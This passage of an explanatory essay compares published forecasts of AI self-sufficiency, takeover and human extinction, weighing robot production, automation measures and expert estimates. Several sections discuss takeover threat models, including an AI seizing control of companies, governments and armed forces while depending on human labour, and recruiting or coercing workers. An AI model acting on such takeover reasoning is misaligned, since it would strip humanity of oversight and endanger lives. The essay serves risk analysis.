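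All the forecasters in the group now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo gave it only a 50 per cent chance before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The main new evidence that Lifland and colleagues cite is METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

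Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow its progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives evidence against very short timelines. He looks at how people at OpenAI and Google use AI for real work, and finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because it has published less detail, so his findings don't directly contradict METR's.

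None of these milestones requires a robot. If Cotra is right that robots mostly lack good control, faster progress in software should bring self-sufficiency closer, and her January forecast may now be out of date. Faster progress should change Lee's forecast much less, because he had already accepted that AI might have the necessary mental abilities within ten years. Cotra and Lee may therefore disagree more now than when they made their forecasts.

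### Warnings about takeover

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave three lectures, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He also said that he had no quantitative model and that any such number was a subjective opinion.

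In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. Constantin (2026) correctly describes this as a takeover forecast in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano thinks many people might die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if they could not keep the environment habitable, but his definition of takeover includes cases in which everyone survives.

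The ceiling on extinction doesn't limit his forecast, because an AI can take over while it still needs human workers. It would almost certainly need them in 2027. If output of humanoid robots keeps doubling every six months, factories will have made only about 340,000 by the end of that year, well short of the millions Cotra expects an AI to need. An AI that took over in 2027 would therefore have a strong reason to keep many people alive, unless it could manage with far fewer robots than that.

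In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, guessed that American lawmakers had perhaps 12 months left to act, or slightly longer, according to NDTV Profit's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). People could easily misread this as a prediction of when extinction would happen, but it is compatible with extinction decades later or with no extinction at all.

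### Forecasts of extinction

Few public figures forecast extinction by a particular date, but Soares, the president of MIRI, does. In October 2026 an interviewer asked him whether humans might not be around in ten years, and Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* quotes his answer: "More than 50% that we don't have a decade".

That is far above the 2036 ceiling under Lee's forecast. It is barely possible under Cotra's, and only if self-sufficient AI nearly always killed everyone almost immediately. Soares probably expects self-sufficiency sooner than Cotra did in January, since he thinks a superintelligence could invent its own way of making things. His forecast therefore depends on whether the argument about new technology is right.

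In *The Problem*, which sets out MIRI's official position, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. They would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, but they don't give a date for extinction or say how long people would survive after such AI arrived.

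Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was more than a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but then describes the forecast as being about 2030, which is about six years too early. If Cotra's forecast is right, a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2036 means that about a fifth of the futures with self-sufficient AI would end in extinction by then. The same chance by 2031 would require about two fifths, with much less time for the killing. If Lee's forecast is right, Hubinger's figure is too high even for 2036.

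Shendruk's main criticism is that these percentages look scientific but have no data behind them. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to the inputs to the ceiling. Hinton largely agrees. He recently put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent but told CNN that anyone giving such a number was making a wild guess.

Other well-known estimates are even harder to interpret. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent, and that Elon Musk has put the chance of "doom" at about 20 per cent. Neither estimate comes with a date or a clear definition of the event, so neither can be compared with the ceiling.

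The Deccan Chronicle headline *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) gives a date but doesn't make clear what the risk is. The researcher, Nikola Jurkovic, warned about threats to human survival, critical infrastructure and livelihoods. If the 50 per cent referred to extinction, it would be about twice the 2031 ceiling based on Cotra's forecast, but a 50 per cent chance of losing control would not conflict with that ceiling.

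Surveys can also combine extinction with loss of control. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause humanity's downfall before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the question counted either extinction or a comparably serious and permanent loss of control. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought it was low, and some thought nobody knew enough to estimate it. Someone who accepted Lee's forecast could give an estimate as high as the professors', but most of that risk would have to be loss of control.

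The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament treated extinction separately from other disasters and counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, and 3 per cent among AI experts. Build-out times can't explain these low estimates, because 2100 is 24 years after Lee's median date for self-sufficient AI. The forecasters must have doubted that AI would try to kill everyone or that it would succeed.

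### Does dependence make people safer?

The optimistic interpretation is that an AI's dependence on people gives them time to test AI systems, improve security and agree on rules. An AI's preparations for doing without people might also reveal that it is misaligned. This is most reassuring if Lee is right, since people would then have decades to notice a problem before anything could safely replace them.

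The pessimistic interpretation is that people will see that robots are still bad at repairing power lines and relax, even though AI could meanwhile gain control of AI companies, governments and armed forces. Cotra warns against waiting until AI is obviously self-sufficient before adopting safety measures. Christiano doubts that current risk assessment and governance are good enough for people to notice when things start going wrong and respond properly.

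Competition could also shorten the time available, because people who could use that time to prevent extinction might build the robots instead. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in an interview that he expects enormous pressure to let superintelligences run a robot economy, because whoever built one first would gain a huge economic and military advantage.

Both interpretations can be correct, because one is about when extinction could happen and the other is about when people could lose control. AI's dependence on people makes extinction in the next few years less likely, but it gives little protection against losing control in that period. After a loss of control, the remaining time helps only if people can still act.

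### What to measure

Cotra and Lee discussed what evidence would change their minds. Another measure is how much of the relevant work has been automated, which the AI safety group Apollo Research wants reported to the government, according to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*.

| Indicator | Proposed by | Latest figure | Main warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share of chip and power work | Cotra | No detailed map exists | AI is close to self-sufficiency |
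| Output and quality of humanoid robots | Cotra and Lee | About 16,000 made in 2025 | AI is close to self-sufficiency |
| Cost and repair of robots | Lee | No good public figures | AI is close to self-sufficiency |
| Number of people AI still needs | Cotra | Tens of millions, her guess | A small group could keep AI running |
| Automated share of AI development | Apollo Research | No complete public figure | People are losing control of AI development |

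Lee treats humanoid robots as an early warning of AI self-sufficiency. If companies made rapid progress in robotics but built very few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. He would take a boom in cheap humanoids, even ones with mediocre hands, as a sign that self-sufficiency could come fairly soon. Cotra thinks specialised machines could do much of the work instead, so she would also measure how much of each factory and power station runs without people. Tracking both makes sense, because a count of humanoids would miss a mine run by specialised machines, while the share of tasks automated might hide the few that still needed a person.

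The number of people AI still needs is the most direct measure, but the hardest to obtain. Cotra would track how this number shrinks over time, because an AI could recruit or coerce a thousand workers much more easily than a million.

Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to control robots doing simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If it can't by then, that would count against Cotra's view that better software will quickly make existing robots useful. Even if it can, Lee would want to know how often the robots broke down.
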